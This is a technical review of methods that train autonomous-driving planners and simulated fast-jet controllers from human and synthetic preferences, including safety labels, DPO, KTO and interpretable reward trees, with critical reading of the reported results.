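The task scores are relative to PreSa, so it scores 1 by definition. PreSa came first on both measures in both tasks, which is encouraging because safer cars often do worse at the task. But the judges saw only 10 drives per method from each of three training runs. If that means 30 drives per method for each task, PreSa's safety lead over general preferences at the intersection is about two drives.

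The winning method, PreSa, also had more answers to learn from, as in the feature-question study by Basu and colleagues. PreSa used three answers for each pair of clips (one preference and two safety labels), while the car trained on general preferences used one.

These results are still the most direct evidence that PreSa reduced danger, because people judged the driving itself. The simulator registers collisions, so the researchers could easily have checked these judgements against a crash count, but they don't report one. Even with PreSa, the judges called about one drive in seven unsafe, which would be far too high a rate on a real road.

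### What a low cost means in simulation

Most of the tests used a synthetic oracle, which labelled 10,000 pairs of clips per task and marked a clip as safe if its cost stayed under a limit. The driving tests ran in the MetaDrive simulator and covered nine combinations of road difficulty and traffic density. The rewards below are scaled so that 0 is the lowest recorded return and 1 is the highest. Costs are given as multiples of the limit, so anything up to 1 counts as safe.

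| Method | What it learns from | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying all driving | Recordings | 0.42 | 2.06 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | True rewards and costs | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Safe RLHF | Preferences and safety labels | 0.37 | 1.25 |
| Copying safe clips | Safety labels | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| One combined label | Whether a clip is both safe and preferred | 0.00 | 0.09 |
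| PreSa | Preferences and safety labels | 0.32 | 0.51 |

PreSa stayed under the cost limit on all nine tasks. When researchers merged the two answers into one label, the car incurred almost no cost because it made almost no progress. The Constrained Decision Transformer, which used the true rewards and costs, earned more reward than PreSa but exceeded the limit on two tasks.

A robot can stay under the cost limit even when something goes wrong. On BulletGym, a set of simulated robot tasks from the same benchmark, the researchers used limits of 10, 20 and 40, and a robot with a limit of 40 can accumulate a cost of 40 and still count as safe. The oracle also took its safety labels from the cost that the researchers later measured. These tests therefore show only that PreSa can infer the simulator's definition of harm from yes-or-no labels and keep that cost down.

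The results on other robots were weaker. The main text lists ten tasks from another set, SafetyGym, on which PreSa's cost averages 0.78. Over all 21 tasks in the appendix, the average is 1.23, which is over the limit.

PreSa also needs a lot of labels. On the eight BulletGym tasks, average cost fell from 2.01 with 100 pairs to 1.09 with 500 and 0.84 with 2,000. Flipping 20% of the safety labels for a simulated drone flying in a circle raised its cost from 0.72 to 1.20. Tired raters could plausibly make that many mistakes on close calls.

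In another test, the researchers removed every pair in which the preferred clip or both clips were unsafe. Average reward on the BulletGym tasks fell from 0.41 to 0.05, and average cost rose from 0.81 to 1.77. Asking people which of two clips does the task better is evidently useful even if neither is safe.

### Giving a reason for each choice

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) keep the reward function and adjust the strength of each label according to the reason for it. They collected feedback from real people and used Car Racing, a simple top-down game in which the only danger is leaving the track for the grass or kerb.

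The researchers trained a neural network on 600 recorded games to predict what the screen would show next. A person then drove in this learned simulator for about five minutes in total and deliberately made some mistakes. The rater watched pairs of short clips from those drives and said whether each clip was safe. If only one was safe, the software recorded it as the better clip. If both were safe, the rater chose the better one or called them equal.

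In the first case, the target probability that the safe clip is better is 1, while in the second, the target for the preferred clip is only 0.75. With beta at 1 in the Bradley–Terry model, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a difference of 1.1 between the two returns. No finite difference gives a probability of 1, so the fitting procedure keeps pushing the returns apart. Danger therefore affects the reward more than speed or style does.

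After 500 questions, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on ordinary preferences. It slowed down for bends, so it made somewhat less progress. The safety questions added little work. An answer took 7.9 seconds on average, compared with 7.4 for an ordinary comparison that allowed ties.

A second person labelled the same clips. Among the pairs that neither person skipped, the two disagreed on 2% of those with an unsafe clip and 23% of those without one. This is a good reason to ask about safety separately, because a combined question mixes answers that people largely share with answers that depend on taste. The 2% figure is low partly because a car on the grass is easy to see, and many of the skipped pairs were ambiguous. People would probably disagree more about whether a gap in traffic was too small.

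Mistakes about safety did the most damage. When the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, the car drove only slightly worse. Once they corrupted more than 15% of the answers about pairs with an unsafe clip, it could no longer drive well or stay off the grass.

The benefit was less clear in a harder version with potholes and other cars. Giving all three dangers more weight than ordinary preferences reduced collisions with cars but increased the time on grass and the number of potholes hit. When the researchers reduced the weight on hitting cars, the car also hit more potholes, because collisions knocked it into them. With slightly less weight on grass, it hit no cars and very few potholes but left the road more often. Fixed weights penalise leaving the road equally everywhere, though it may be the right choice beside an empty verge and a terrible one beside a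 pavement.

This scheme also records two unsafe clips as equally bad, so brushing the kerb counts the same as driving off across the grass. The PreSa experiment with the missing pairs suggests that this loses useful information, although that experiment used different tasks and a different method.

### Reading drivers' brain signals

In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) used scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of 20 licensed drivers, instead of asking them to judge anything. The participants drove in the CARLA simulator with a virtual-reality headset, steering wheel and pedals. The researchers excluded another 12 participants because they got motion sickness or didn't engage enough with the task.

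In the main scenario, each driver followed a car that braked without warning. An unexpected event tends to produce a peak in brain activity 300 to 500 milliseconds later. Zhuang and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from images of the road whether a strong peak would follow, and its predictions were 82% accurate. They then used reinforcement learning to train a car, which didn't require anyone to wear electrodes. At each moment, they subtracted up to 1 point from the car's reward, depending on the network's estimate of how likely a strong peak was.

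The researchers kept several hand-written terms in the reward, including a 100-point penalty for a collision and a bonus for a good following distance. The brain-signal term may help because it penalises a dangerous scene before any crash happens. They compared the resulting car with others, one of which learned from 2,000 ordinary comparisons by three people, about 10 hours of work. CARLA's driving score, out of 100, combines the distance completed with a penalty for each collision:

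| Training method | Emergency braking | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
| Collisions as a separate, limited cost | 35 ± 34 | 32 ± 22 |
| Human comparisons | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| Predicted brain response | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

The brain-signal car had the highest average in both scenarios, in towns where it had not trained. But each method had only five training runs, and the results varied so much that the brain-signal car's lead over the car trained on comparisons could be due to chance. Its large improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning in emergency braking is more convincing.

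Those scores reflect fewer simulated collisions, and collisions are a closer measure of real harm than time on the grass. But the scores don't show that the drivers would approve of the car's handling. The brain response reflects surprise and effort, and a good manoeuvre can still surprise a driver. The drivers also produced these signals during their own driving, and the study did not ask them to rate the resulting car.

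### Choosing between harms

Safety labels work best when at least one option is safe. *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) studied 200 situations in which braking won't prevent an imminent collision. The car must keep going, swerve left or swerve right. Two people from a college population compared the options and chose the more ethical one, and the researchers fitted a reward model to their answers.

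Each situation in this task is a list of 40 numbers describing features such as the car's speed and the pedestrians in each direction. The software makes a single choice per situation, so the task hardly counts as driving. The researchers designed the list to match the CARLA simulator but did not run the scenarios in it.

Mbrice and colleagues measured how often the trained policy chose the option with the fewest pedestrian casualties. The policy trained with human feedback did so in 42.5% of test situations, while training on a hand-written reward without human feedback peaked at 90.3%. They conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over saving the most people, and that the policy faithfully learned this preference.

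A training failure seems at least as likely. The policy trained on human feedback sometimes swerved right but never left, although swerving left would have caused the fewest casualties in half of the situations. An aversion to actively causing harm would apply in both directions, and the researchers offer no moral reason to treat left and right differently. After analyzing the reward signals, they also attribute part of the problem to the reward model overfitting noise in the preferences. With only two raters, it is hard to tell a shared moral view from a few odd answers.

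Separate safety labels would not have solved this, because a rater could reasonably call all three options unsafe, and someone would still have to say which was worst and why.

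## Road planners trained on preferred trajectories

The cars in the earlier studies learned in simulators with simple traffic. Planners meant for real roads mostly learn from recordings of people driving. Such a planner takes camera images, the car's recent motion and an instruction such as "go left", and proposes one or more paths, each a series of positions for the next four or five seconds. Training makes the planner more likely to propose the path the human driver took.

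Planners that copy human driving are usually trained with a loss that depends only on the distance from the human's path. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the weakness of this loss with emergency braking. If the driver brakes hard behind another car, a planned path that stops two metres earlier than the driver did is probably harmless, while one that stops two metres later may hit the car in front, but both get the same penalty.

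Preference training comes after this copying stage, when the planner can already propose several plausible paths. The planner then learns from the labels which ones to favour. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation* (2023), an early version, used human preferences to make the other cars in simulated traffic behave more realistically.

### Fitting a reward, then reinforcement learning

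One way to use the labels is to fit a reward model R, which gives each path a number, by minimising the same Bradley–Terry log-loss as in the earlier studies. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the planner to maximise:

objective = average R of the planner's paths − c × (distance from the original planner)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the planner's probabilities have changed. The constant c sets how heavily that change is penalized. Without this term, training could make the planner worse at normal driving by favoring trajectories that the reward model scores too highly.

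Several recent systems use a version called group relative policy optimisation. The planner draws a group of paths for the same scene, and the software compares each path's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four paths score 9, 7, 7 and 5, their advantages are 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the first path more likely and the last less likely.

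### Adjusting the planner directly

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, removes the reward model. It relies on a piece of algebra. The planner that maximises the objective above gives each path a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(R / c). Turning this around gives:

R(path) = c × log [new probability / original probability] + constant

The constant is the same for every path in a scene, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. Engineers can therefore skip R and train the planner on the labels themselves:

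loss = − log σ(c × [log (new / original) for the chosen path − log (new / original) for the rejected path])

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The loss falls as the planner becomes more likely than its original version to pick the chosen path, or less likely to pick the rejected one. PreSa's clip scores, in the previous section, use the same ratio.

Suppose training raises the chosen path's probability from 20% to 30% and cuts the rejected path's from 30% to 15%. The two ratios are 1.5 and 0.5, so the planner has shifted by a factor of 3 in favour of the chosen path. When c is 1, the model gives the label a probability of 0.75, up from 0.5 before training. When c is 0.1, the value Shang and colleagues use, the same shift gives only 0.53, so training keeps pushing the planner further from where it started.

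DPO needs two paths from the same scene. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, or KTO, only needs a verdict on each path, desirable or undesirable. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, use this form:

gain = log (new probability / original probability)

value = σ(c × (gain − z)) for a desirable path, or σ(c × (z − gain)) for an undesirable one

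loss = average of w × (1 − value)

Here z is the average gain over a reference set of middling paths, and w is a weight, which can differ between desirable and undesirable paths. Training pushes the gain of desirable paths above z and that of undesirable paths below it. If z is 0, c and w are 1, and the planner doubles a path's probability, the loss is 0.33 for a desirable path and 0.67 for an undesirable one. Each path adds at most w to the total before averaging, which limits the damage from one badly wrong label, whereas the DPO loss has no upper bound.

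All these formulas work equally well whether a person or a program made the labels, but the source of the labels matters a great deal when judging the results.

### Ratings from people at Waymo

The robotaxi company Waymo has published a large set of human judgements on road driving. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 recordings of rare situations, such as animals on the road, construction zones and cars cutting in. For each recording in the validation and test sets, a trained rater finds the moment when the driver has to make a decision. An existing model generates up to 64 possible paths from that moment, software narrows them to about a dozen, and the rater picks three and scores them from 0 to 10.

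Every path starts with 10 points. Raters take off 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. They can deduct more when a path has several faults. The scores are human judgements made with a checklist, which can give odd results. For example, by the written rules, a path whose only fault is a near miss scores 8, above the 6 that Waymo treats as the minimum for a safe and feasible path.

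A new planner will rarely propose exactly one of the three rated paths, so Waymo uses a formula called the rater feedback score. It compares positions after 3 and 5 seconds. At higher speeds, the planner gets a rated path's full score if it is within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways of that path at 3 seconds, and within 1.8 and 7.2 metres at 5 seconds. The limits shrink to half that size at low speeds. Outside them, the score decays:

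score = rating × 0.1^(error / limit − 1)

The error and limit come from whichever direction is worse. At each of the two times, the software takes the best score over the three rated paths. It then averages the two scores and raises any result below 4 to 4.

For example, suppose a planner stays close to a path rated 9 for the first 3 seconds but is 2.25 metres to one side of it at 5 seconds. That is 1.25 times the limit, so the planner scores 9 at the 3-second check and 5.1 at the 5-second check, for an average of 7.0.

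The rater feedback score is more forgiving than measuring distance from the one path the human drove, because there is often more than one good response. Among 19 planners submitted to Waymo, the two measures were only loosely related. But the score's formula uses just two positions, so a path that lurches between them can score as well as a smooth one. Because of the floor, turning the wrong way scores the same as driving into a wall. The score is a reasonable measure of whether the planner chose a sensible manoeuvre, but not of how well it handled the car.

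### Training on human judgements

*Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) used Waymo's ratings directly as a reward. Its planner is a vision-language model first trained on 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of Waymo's recordings. The team then trained it with group relative policy optimisation on the 479 rated scenes in the validation set, which contain 1,437 rated paths. The reward was the rater feedback score plus a term for writing out the path in the correct format.

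Preference training raised the planner's score on Waymo's hidden test ratings from 7.91 to 7.99, and the planner placed first in the company's 2025 challenge. The version without preference training would also have beaten every other entry. On the validation set, that version had already scored 8.12, close to the 8.13 scored by the paths Waymo's own vehicles had taken, so training on the ratings had little room to improve results on this measure.

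In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), the ratings came at the end instead. Their system, TrajHF, aims for a more aggressive style, although people in the study by Basu and colleagues tended to prefer a car that drove more defensively than they did. The researchers, some of them from the Chinese car maker Li Auto, used records of drivers taking over the controls to identify situations where style matters, such as when a driver must decide whether to overtake a cyclist. They collected 4,489 clips of people driving aggressively in such situations, labelling them automatically and checking some at random by hand.

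TrajHF's reward is the negative of the distance between the planner's path and the aggressive driver's, measured both as an average over the whole path and at its end. TrajHF does not fit a reward model or ask anyone to compare paths during training. Distance is a strange choice of reward, because Li and colleagues found that it does not reliably show whether a path involves overtaking.

The researchers therefore asked five professional annotators to compare the planner's paths before and after training, without telling them which was which. The annotators judged that the new paths matched the aggressive style as well as or better than the old ones 75% of the time. The same was true 65% of the time for a planner that simply copied the same clips. The researchers had picked the 199 test clips because the original planner was far from the intended style in them. The annotators were judging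 whether the driving was aggressive, so the results don't show whether they approved of it.

### When an AI model makes the choices

Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026), in *VL-DPO*, had an AI model make the training labels and then tested the result against human ratings. For each scene, their planner proposed 12 paths. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model from Google, looked at the camera images and a map of each path, worked through the hazards and chose one. Pairing its choice with each of the others gave 11 labels per scene for DPO. The planner's rater feedback scores on Waymo's data were:

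| Training | Rater feedback score |
|---|---|
| Original planner | 7.29 |
| DPO on the AI model's choices | 7.44 |
| Copying the path that raters scored highest | 7.84 |
| Copying, plus DPO on human preferences | 8.01 |
| Copying, plus DPO on the AI model's choices | 8.16 |

Most of the improvement came from copying a path that people had picked as the best. DPO then added 0.32 with the AI model's labels and 0.17 with human labels.

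These results do not show that the AI model judges driving better than people do. The human ratings provided only 3 pairs per scene, compared with 11 from the AI model, and covered paths from another planner rather than this planner's own proposals. When the researchers used the AI model only to select a path, the score was 7.30, barely above the 7.23 for the path to which the planner assigned the highest probability. The planner trained on human preferences also came closer to the raters' favourite path, at an average distance of 2.67 metres compared with 2.88.

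### Preferences made by a formula

In many papers on "preference" training for driving, nobody expresses a preference. A program scores the paths and the higher score wins, as with the synthetic oracles in earlier sections. The usual formula is the PDM score from NAVSIM, a benchmark that uses recorded road scenes:

score = no collision × on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

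Each term runs from 0 to 1, and papers usually report the total out of 100. The whole score can drop to zero if the planner is at fault in a collision or leaves the drivable area. A safe path that gets 0.8 for progress and full marks for everything else scores 92.

DriveDPO, by Shang and colleagues, selects from a fixed set of 8,192 paths. The planner first learns to favour paths that have a high PDM score and are close to the human's. It is then trained with DPO, which needs a chosen and a rejected path. For a given scene, the software samples 1,024 paths from the planner and chooses the one that best combines a high PDM score with closeness to the human's path. The rejected path is the closest to the human's among those with a PDM score below 30, so the planner learns to avoid paths that resemble the human's but score poorly.

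The software can make such a pair wherever it finds a suitable path to reject, and NAVSIM has about 103,000 training samples. DPO raised the average PDM score from 88.8 to 90.0, while the human drivers' own paths score 94.8. The result was only 89.3 when the researchers simply rejected the path with the lowest combined score instead of choosing it more carefully.

Chen and colleagues apply KTO in a planner called EMPlan, published in September 2026. It starts from only 256 paths and adjusts each one to fit the scene, so it takes just 21 milliseconds to plan. To make labels, the software keeps the quarter of the candidates that are closest to the human's path and gives each a reward:

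R = 0.1 × log(similarity to human) + 0.5 × log(no collision) + 0.5 × log(on the road) + log(the weighted average in the PDM score)

Paths with a reward above −0.6 are desirable, those below −1.0 are undesirable, and those in between supply the reference point z. A path that scores 1 on the first three terms and 0.5 on the last has a reward of −0.69, which puts it in the middle group. If it scored 0.6 on the last term, its reward would be −0.51 and it would count as desirable. The logarithms prevent good progress from making up for a likely collision, because a safety term close to zero makes the whole reward strongly negative.

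Fine-tuning raised EMPlan's PDM score from 88.3 to 89.6. It is unclear how much of this gain came from KTO, because the planner also learned to predict the rewards of all its candidates at the same time. Replacing reward prediction with a different kind of extra training reduced the score to 89.0, and the researchers do not report a run without KTO.

Both systems used nearly the same formula to generate the labels and to score the test. As with a synthetic oracle, the gains are therefore not evidence that a skilled driver would prefer the new paths.

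### Does the formula agree with people?

*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie et al., 2026) tested an extended version of the PDM score, which adds terms such as lane keeping, on 862 pairs of trajectories from NAVSIM scenes. GPT-4 labelled the better trajectory in each pair, and people verified the labels. The extended score picked the preferred trajectory 56.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Choosing the trajectory closer to the human driver's matched the label 70.5% of the time.

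This is probably because the right action depends on the situation. Steering around roadworks may mean crossing into the opposite lane, which the formula penalises. Xu, Lin and colleagues similarly object to the original PDM score because a careful driver might steer partly off the road to avoid an emergency. In DriveJudge, a vision-language model selects the rules that apply to the scene, and the software then calculates only those. The best version agreed with 82.8% of the labels after training on other human judgements and preference pairs.

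These results are evidence against treating formula-made labels as human preferences, but they don't show that the formula is useless. Clear-cut cases, such as a path that hits a pedestrian, may be rare among these pairs. People who check an AI model's answers may also be inclined to accept them. DriveDPO and EMPlan also reward similarity to the human's path, and that similarity was the better guide in this test.

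### Scoring a path or letting the planner drive

Nearly all the results so far come from open-loop tests, in which the planner proposes a path for a recorded scene and software scores it, but the car never drives that path. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives in a simulator, and each action changes the scene that follows. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) calls closed-loop testing the more faithful measure, because every situation a driver meets on a real road depends partly on their earlier actions, including mistakes.

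NAVSIM falls between these descriptions. Its original version moves the car along the proposed path for four seconds while other road users repeat their recorded movements. If the planner pulls out in front of a van, the van does not brake. Li and colleagues call their NAVSIM results closed-loop, but *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classifies this version as open-loop because the planner plans only once and nothing reacts to the car.

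In an open-loop test, a planner that drifts 20 centimetres towards the kerb is penalised only slightly, and the next recorded scene puts it back where the human was. In a closed-loop test, it has to continue from the wrong position, which may be unlike anything in its training data. Open-loop tests can also be too harsh. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that they often penalise a valid manoeuvre because the human chose a different one.

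*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results on NAVSIM with those on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. Bench2Drive's driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A planner that completes a route but commits both offences scores 42.

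For seven planners, average distance from the human's path had no significant correlation with the driving score. The PDM score correlated with it much more strongly, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight planners. But one planner ranked third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to penalties for slow, overcautious driving. That explanation is doubtful because, by their account, the version of Bench2Drive behind these figures leaves slow driving out of the driving score.

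DriveDPO is one of the few preference-trained planners here with closed-loop results. On Bench2Drive, it had a driving score of 62.0 and completed 31% of routes successfully, slightly ahead of the best planner Shang and colleagues compared it with, which scored 59.9 and completed 30%. Its comfort score was 26.8, well below the 46.0 of a planner with a much lower driving score. Shang and colleagues did not report Bench2Drive results for a version without DPO, so the effect of the preference training on these scores is unknown.

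*TakeAD* (2025) addresses the gap between the two kinds of test more directly. It collects moments when an expert took over from the planner and treats the expert's action as the preferred one. The planner first learns to copy these corrections and then learns from the preferences, so its training includes situations caused by its own mistakes.

Bench2Drive scores closed-loop driving by rules, so its results don't measure whether people would approve of the driving. Waymo's ratings come from people, but they apply to single paths in recorded scenes. A convincing test of these planners would have skilled drivers watch or ride through whole closed-loop drives and judge them, as Gong and colleagues' raters did with much simpler simulated cars.

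### Use on public roads

None of the VL-DPO, TrajHF, DriveDPO and EMPlan papers reports driving a preference-trained planner on a public road. Researchers from Waymo, which runs driverless cars, and Li Auto, which sells cars with driver assistance, worked on VL-DPO and TrajHF. Both companies could use this kind of training in their products, and may already do so without having described it in a research paper.

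Shang and colleagues cite a 2019 reinforcement learning system that learned on board a real car to follow a lane, but its reward was based on distance, not human preferences.

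## Fast-jet handling: learning a readable reward from comparisons

Preference training adjusts a road planner's neural network, so nobody can read off which priorities the planner has learned. Bewley and colleagues at the University of Bristol wanted a reward function for fast jets that a pilot or engineer could read. They worked with Thales, an aerospace and defence company that helped fund the research and supplied the first version of the simulator.

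Fast-jet pilots train for years, and their time is scarce. The project aimed to capture some of their judgement in software for planning exercises, pilot training and the testing of other systems. A reward function would score flights by human or artificial pilots and give reasons for the scores. A simulated pilot trained on that function could then demonstrate good handling to trainees. The researchers also suggest fitting a separate reward function to each expert and comparing the functions to find biases and inconsistencies.

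A trainee learns little from a low score without an explanation, and engineers need to check safety-critical software before they trust it. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) argue in *Reward Learning with Trees* that if people can't read a controller's objective, they have almost no chance of working out why it behaves as it does or whether its behaviour matches their preferences.

Synthetic oracles, not pilots, made all the comparisons in both jet studies. Bewley's doctoral thesis, *Tree Models for Interpretable Agents* (January 2024), still lists thorough user evaluations in real-world domains as future work.

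### Two jets in a simple simulator

Every exercise involves an ego jet, which the controller flies, and a reference jet, which is part of the scenario. The reference jet can be another aircraft or just a marker for the position and attitude that the ego jet should reach. The state consists of 37 numbers for the positions, attitudes, velocities and accelerations of both jets. An action consists of pitch, roll, yaw and thrust demands on the ego jet.

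The physics engine includes gravity and air resistance but is heavily simplified, and the researchers don't claim it is realistic. It runs 25 steps for each decision, so the controller acts about once a second. That is fast enough to decide when to turn or descend, but too slow for the rapid small corrections that make up much of a pilot's handling.

| Task | What the reference jet does | What the ego jet should do | When the exercise ends |
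|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | Flies level in a straight line, opposite to the ego jet's initial direction | Turn onto the same path and stay on it | After 20 steps |
| Chase | Flies erratically under random controls | Keep its distance and line of sight without flying too low | After 20 steps |
| Land | Marks the ideal landing position on a runway | Approach safely from a random altitude, attitude and sideways offset | On passing the marker, or after 25 steps |

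The state before an action, the action itself and the state afterwards are described by 78 numbers in total. The researchers reduced these to 30 features after consulting engineers with experience in aerospace simulation and control. The features include the distance between the jets, altitude, roll, g-force, thrust and the angle between the ego jet's nose and the other aircraft.

Each feature describes one step or the change across it. A reward function built from these features cannot directly favour one clean turn over two clumsy ones, because the features do not record earlier turns. It can only penalise momentary signs of clumsiness, such as a high roll rate.

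### What the oracles reward

For Chase, the oracle uses this reward function:

reward = −(|distance − 20| + 10 × line-of-sight error + 5 × |roll| + 100 × [altitude < 50])

The distance term is smallest when the jets are 20 units apart, so it penalises flying too close as much as falling behind. Line-of-sight error is the angle between the ego jet's nose and the direction to the reference jet. The roll term favours upright flight. The expression in square brackets equals 1 when the altitude is below 50 and 0 otherwise.

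Suppose the ego jet is 30 units from its target, points 0.2 radians away from it and has a roll of 0.1 radians. At a safe altitude its reward is −(10 + 2 + 0.5), or −12.5. Just below the altitude limit it is −112.5. One second below the limit therefore reduces the total reward as much as staying 5 units too far away for the whole 20 seconds.

Bewley and colleagues spent several hours designing the oracles and checking that they produced reasonable-looking flight, but they describe the result as only one of many equally reasonable sets. A pilot could easily object to the Chase oracle. Its formula has no term for smoothness, even though the researchers say experts may agree that the task involves trading speed of response against smoothness. It also penalises roll at all times, although an aircraft normally banks to turn.

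The Follow oracle is simpler. It penalises distance, gives a small bonus for closing it, and penalises any difference between the two jets' upward directions. The Land oracle has 15 terms, including penalties for climbing, drifting sideways, high g-force, heavy use of thrust and touching the ground before the runway.

### Why a tree, and how it starts

A weighted sum of the 30 features would be easy to read, but it could not represent the Chase oracle. It would have to reward either more distance or less, so it could not favour a distance of 20. It also could not give altitude a sharp limit. A neural network could do both but would be very hard to read.

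Bewley and colleagues chose a reward tree as a compromise. The tree sorts moments of flight using yes-or-no questions, such as "is the altitude below 50?", and gives the same reward to all moments that reach the same endpoint, or leaf. A tree handles sharp limits well, but it has to approximate a smoothly changing reward with a series of steps, which makes the simple Follow oracle awkward to match.

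The usual way to train a neural network is to adjust its parameters slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. This does not work well for a tree of strict rules. Moving an altitude limit from 50 to 50.1 usually changes no predictions, but occasionally it moves a moment of flight to a different leaf, and the prediction for that moment jumps. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) therefore splits the problem into four stages. The jet studies refine this method.

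The software first estimates a return for each whole trajectory using only the recorded choices, without using what happened in the trajectory. It picks the returns that make those choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry model.

If the oracle never makes mistakes, pushing the returns further apart always improves the fit. The software stops when further changes barely help, then rescales the returns so that their standard deviation equals the average number of steps in a trajectory.

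It also shifts the returns so that they all have the same sign. The choice of sign matters when an exercise can end early. In the 2022 study, the researchers made the returns positive for Follow and Chase, which always last 20 steps, and negative for Land. The negative returns encourage the controller to finish the landing exercise, which usually means success. But the exercise also ends if the jet passes the marker too high, so the tree has to penalize this more heavily than the steps the jet avoids by ending early.

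### Spreading a return over the leaves

The controller needs a reward for each moment, but the software only has returns for whole trajectories. For a tree with a given set of rules, it calculates:

leaf reward = sum over trajectories of [(return / length) × steps in the leaf] / total steps in the leaf

Suppose three trajectories have 20 steps each and returns of 40, 20 and 10. They average 2, 1 and 0.5 per step. If they spend 6, 3 and 1 steps in a leaf, then:

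leaf reward = (2 × 6 + 1 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) / 10 = 1.55

The best trajectory accounts for most of the time in this leaf, so the leaf gets a high reward. An engineer who doubts the 1.55 can trace it back to three trajectories, their step counts and the labels that determined their returns.

The formula gives every step in a trajectory an equal share of the credit or blame. If a jet chases its target perfectly for 19 seconds and then dives below the altitude limit, all 20 steps share the penalty for the poor return. Other trajectories can correct this if they contain the same good flying without the dive. If the good flying and the dive always occur together, the formula can't separate their effects.

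Bewley and Lecue tried more sophisticated methods before choosing this one. In the 2021 version of their paper, they report that fitting all the leaf rewards together by least squares gave extreme values to leaves that only very good or very bad trajectories had visited, sometimes for a single step. They also tried TrueSkill, Microsoft's system for rating video-game players from team results, treating leaves as players and trajectories as teams. It gave plausible rewards for a fixed tree, but it would have taken seconds to evaluate each possible new rule.

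They also rejected the Bradley–Terry model for estimating returns and used Thurstone's related model instead. Their Bradley–Terry estimates were highly skewed, and one wrong label could reorder much of the ranking. The skew may have come from the older algorithms they used to fit the model, which normally work with the exponentials of the returns. In the jet work, Bewley and colleagues went back to Bradley–Terry and found that the change made little difference.

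### Growing and pruning the tree

The tree starts as a single leaf, which gives every moment the same reward. The software considers splitting each leaf on each feature at every midpoint between neighbouring recorded values. With 200 trajectories of 20 steps and 30 features, the first split has up to about 120,000 candidates. The software chooses the split that leaves the fewest wrongly predicted preferences.

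In the example above, suppose the oracle preferred the trajectory with return 40 to the other two, and the one with return 20 to the one with return 10. With a single leaf, every step has a reward of 70 / 60, or 1.17, so each trajectory's total is 23.3. The software counts ties as errors, so all three labels are counted as wrong. Suppose it then adds a rule, such as whether the line-of-sight error is below 0.3, that separates the ten steps in the example from the other 50. By the same formula, the reward for the leaf containing those 50 steps is 1.09.

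| Estimated return | Steps in the 1.55 leaf | Steps in the 1.09 leaf | Return from the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 | 14 | 24.6 |
| 20 | 3 | 17 | 23.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 19 | 22.3 |

One rule has corrected all three predictions. The tree's returns are much closer together than the original estimates because each leaf averages over good and bad trajectories. This doesn't affect the choice of splits, which depends only on the order of the returns.

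Bewley and Lecue had used a different test for splits, the standard one for decision trees that predict numbers. It selects splits that produce leaves whose trajectories have similar returns per step. The test is very fast to calculate, but similar returns within a leaf do not guarantee correct predictions about which trajectory a rater will prefer. Bewley and colleagues compared the two tests on all three jet tasks. They also tried choosing splits by the Bradley–Terry log-loss, but this was much slower and more likely to fit quirks in the data.

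The tree stops growing when no single split would reduce the number of errors, or when it has 100 leaves. Because the software evaluates only one split at a time, it can miss two rules that would help only in combination.

A tree with 100 leaves is hard to read, so the software then removes rules one at a time until only the original leaf is left. At each step it removes the rule whose loss leaves the fewest errors. From all the trees along the way, it keeps the one with the lowest value of:

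errors + 0.005 × number of leaves

The researchers plot errors as a fraction of all labels. On that scale, pruning keeps an extra leaf only if it corrects at least 0.5% of the labels, or five out of 1,000. Pruning also reduces the risk that the tree will reward something that only correlates with good flying.

### Learning while flying

The jet experiments used a training loop like that of Christiano and colleagues. After every flight, the oracle compared the new trajectory with a few earlier ones, and the software rebuilt the tree from all the labels so far. The standard budget of 200 flights and 1,000 labels allowed about five comparisons for each new flight.

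The software picks the earlier flights at random, unlike Sadigh and colleagues' system, which searches for the most informative question. It also regrows the tree from a single leaf every time. When Bewley and colleagues let the software continue from the previous tree, poor early rules tended to persist. The rules still become more stable over time, because each new flight changes a smaller share of the data.

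The controller is based on PETS ("probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling"), which Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. The controller learns a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and then uses it to plan.

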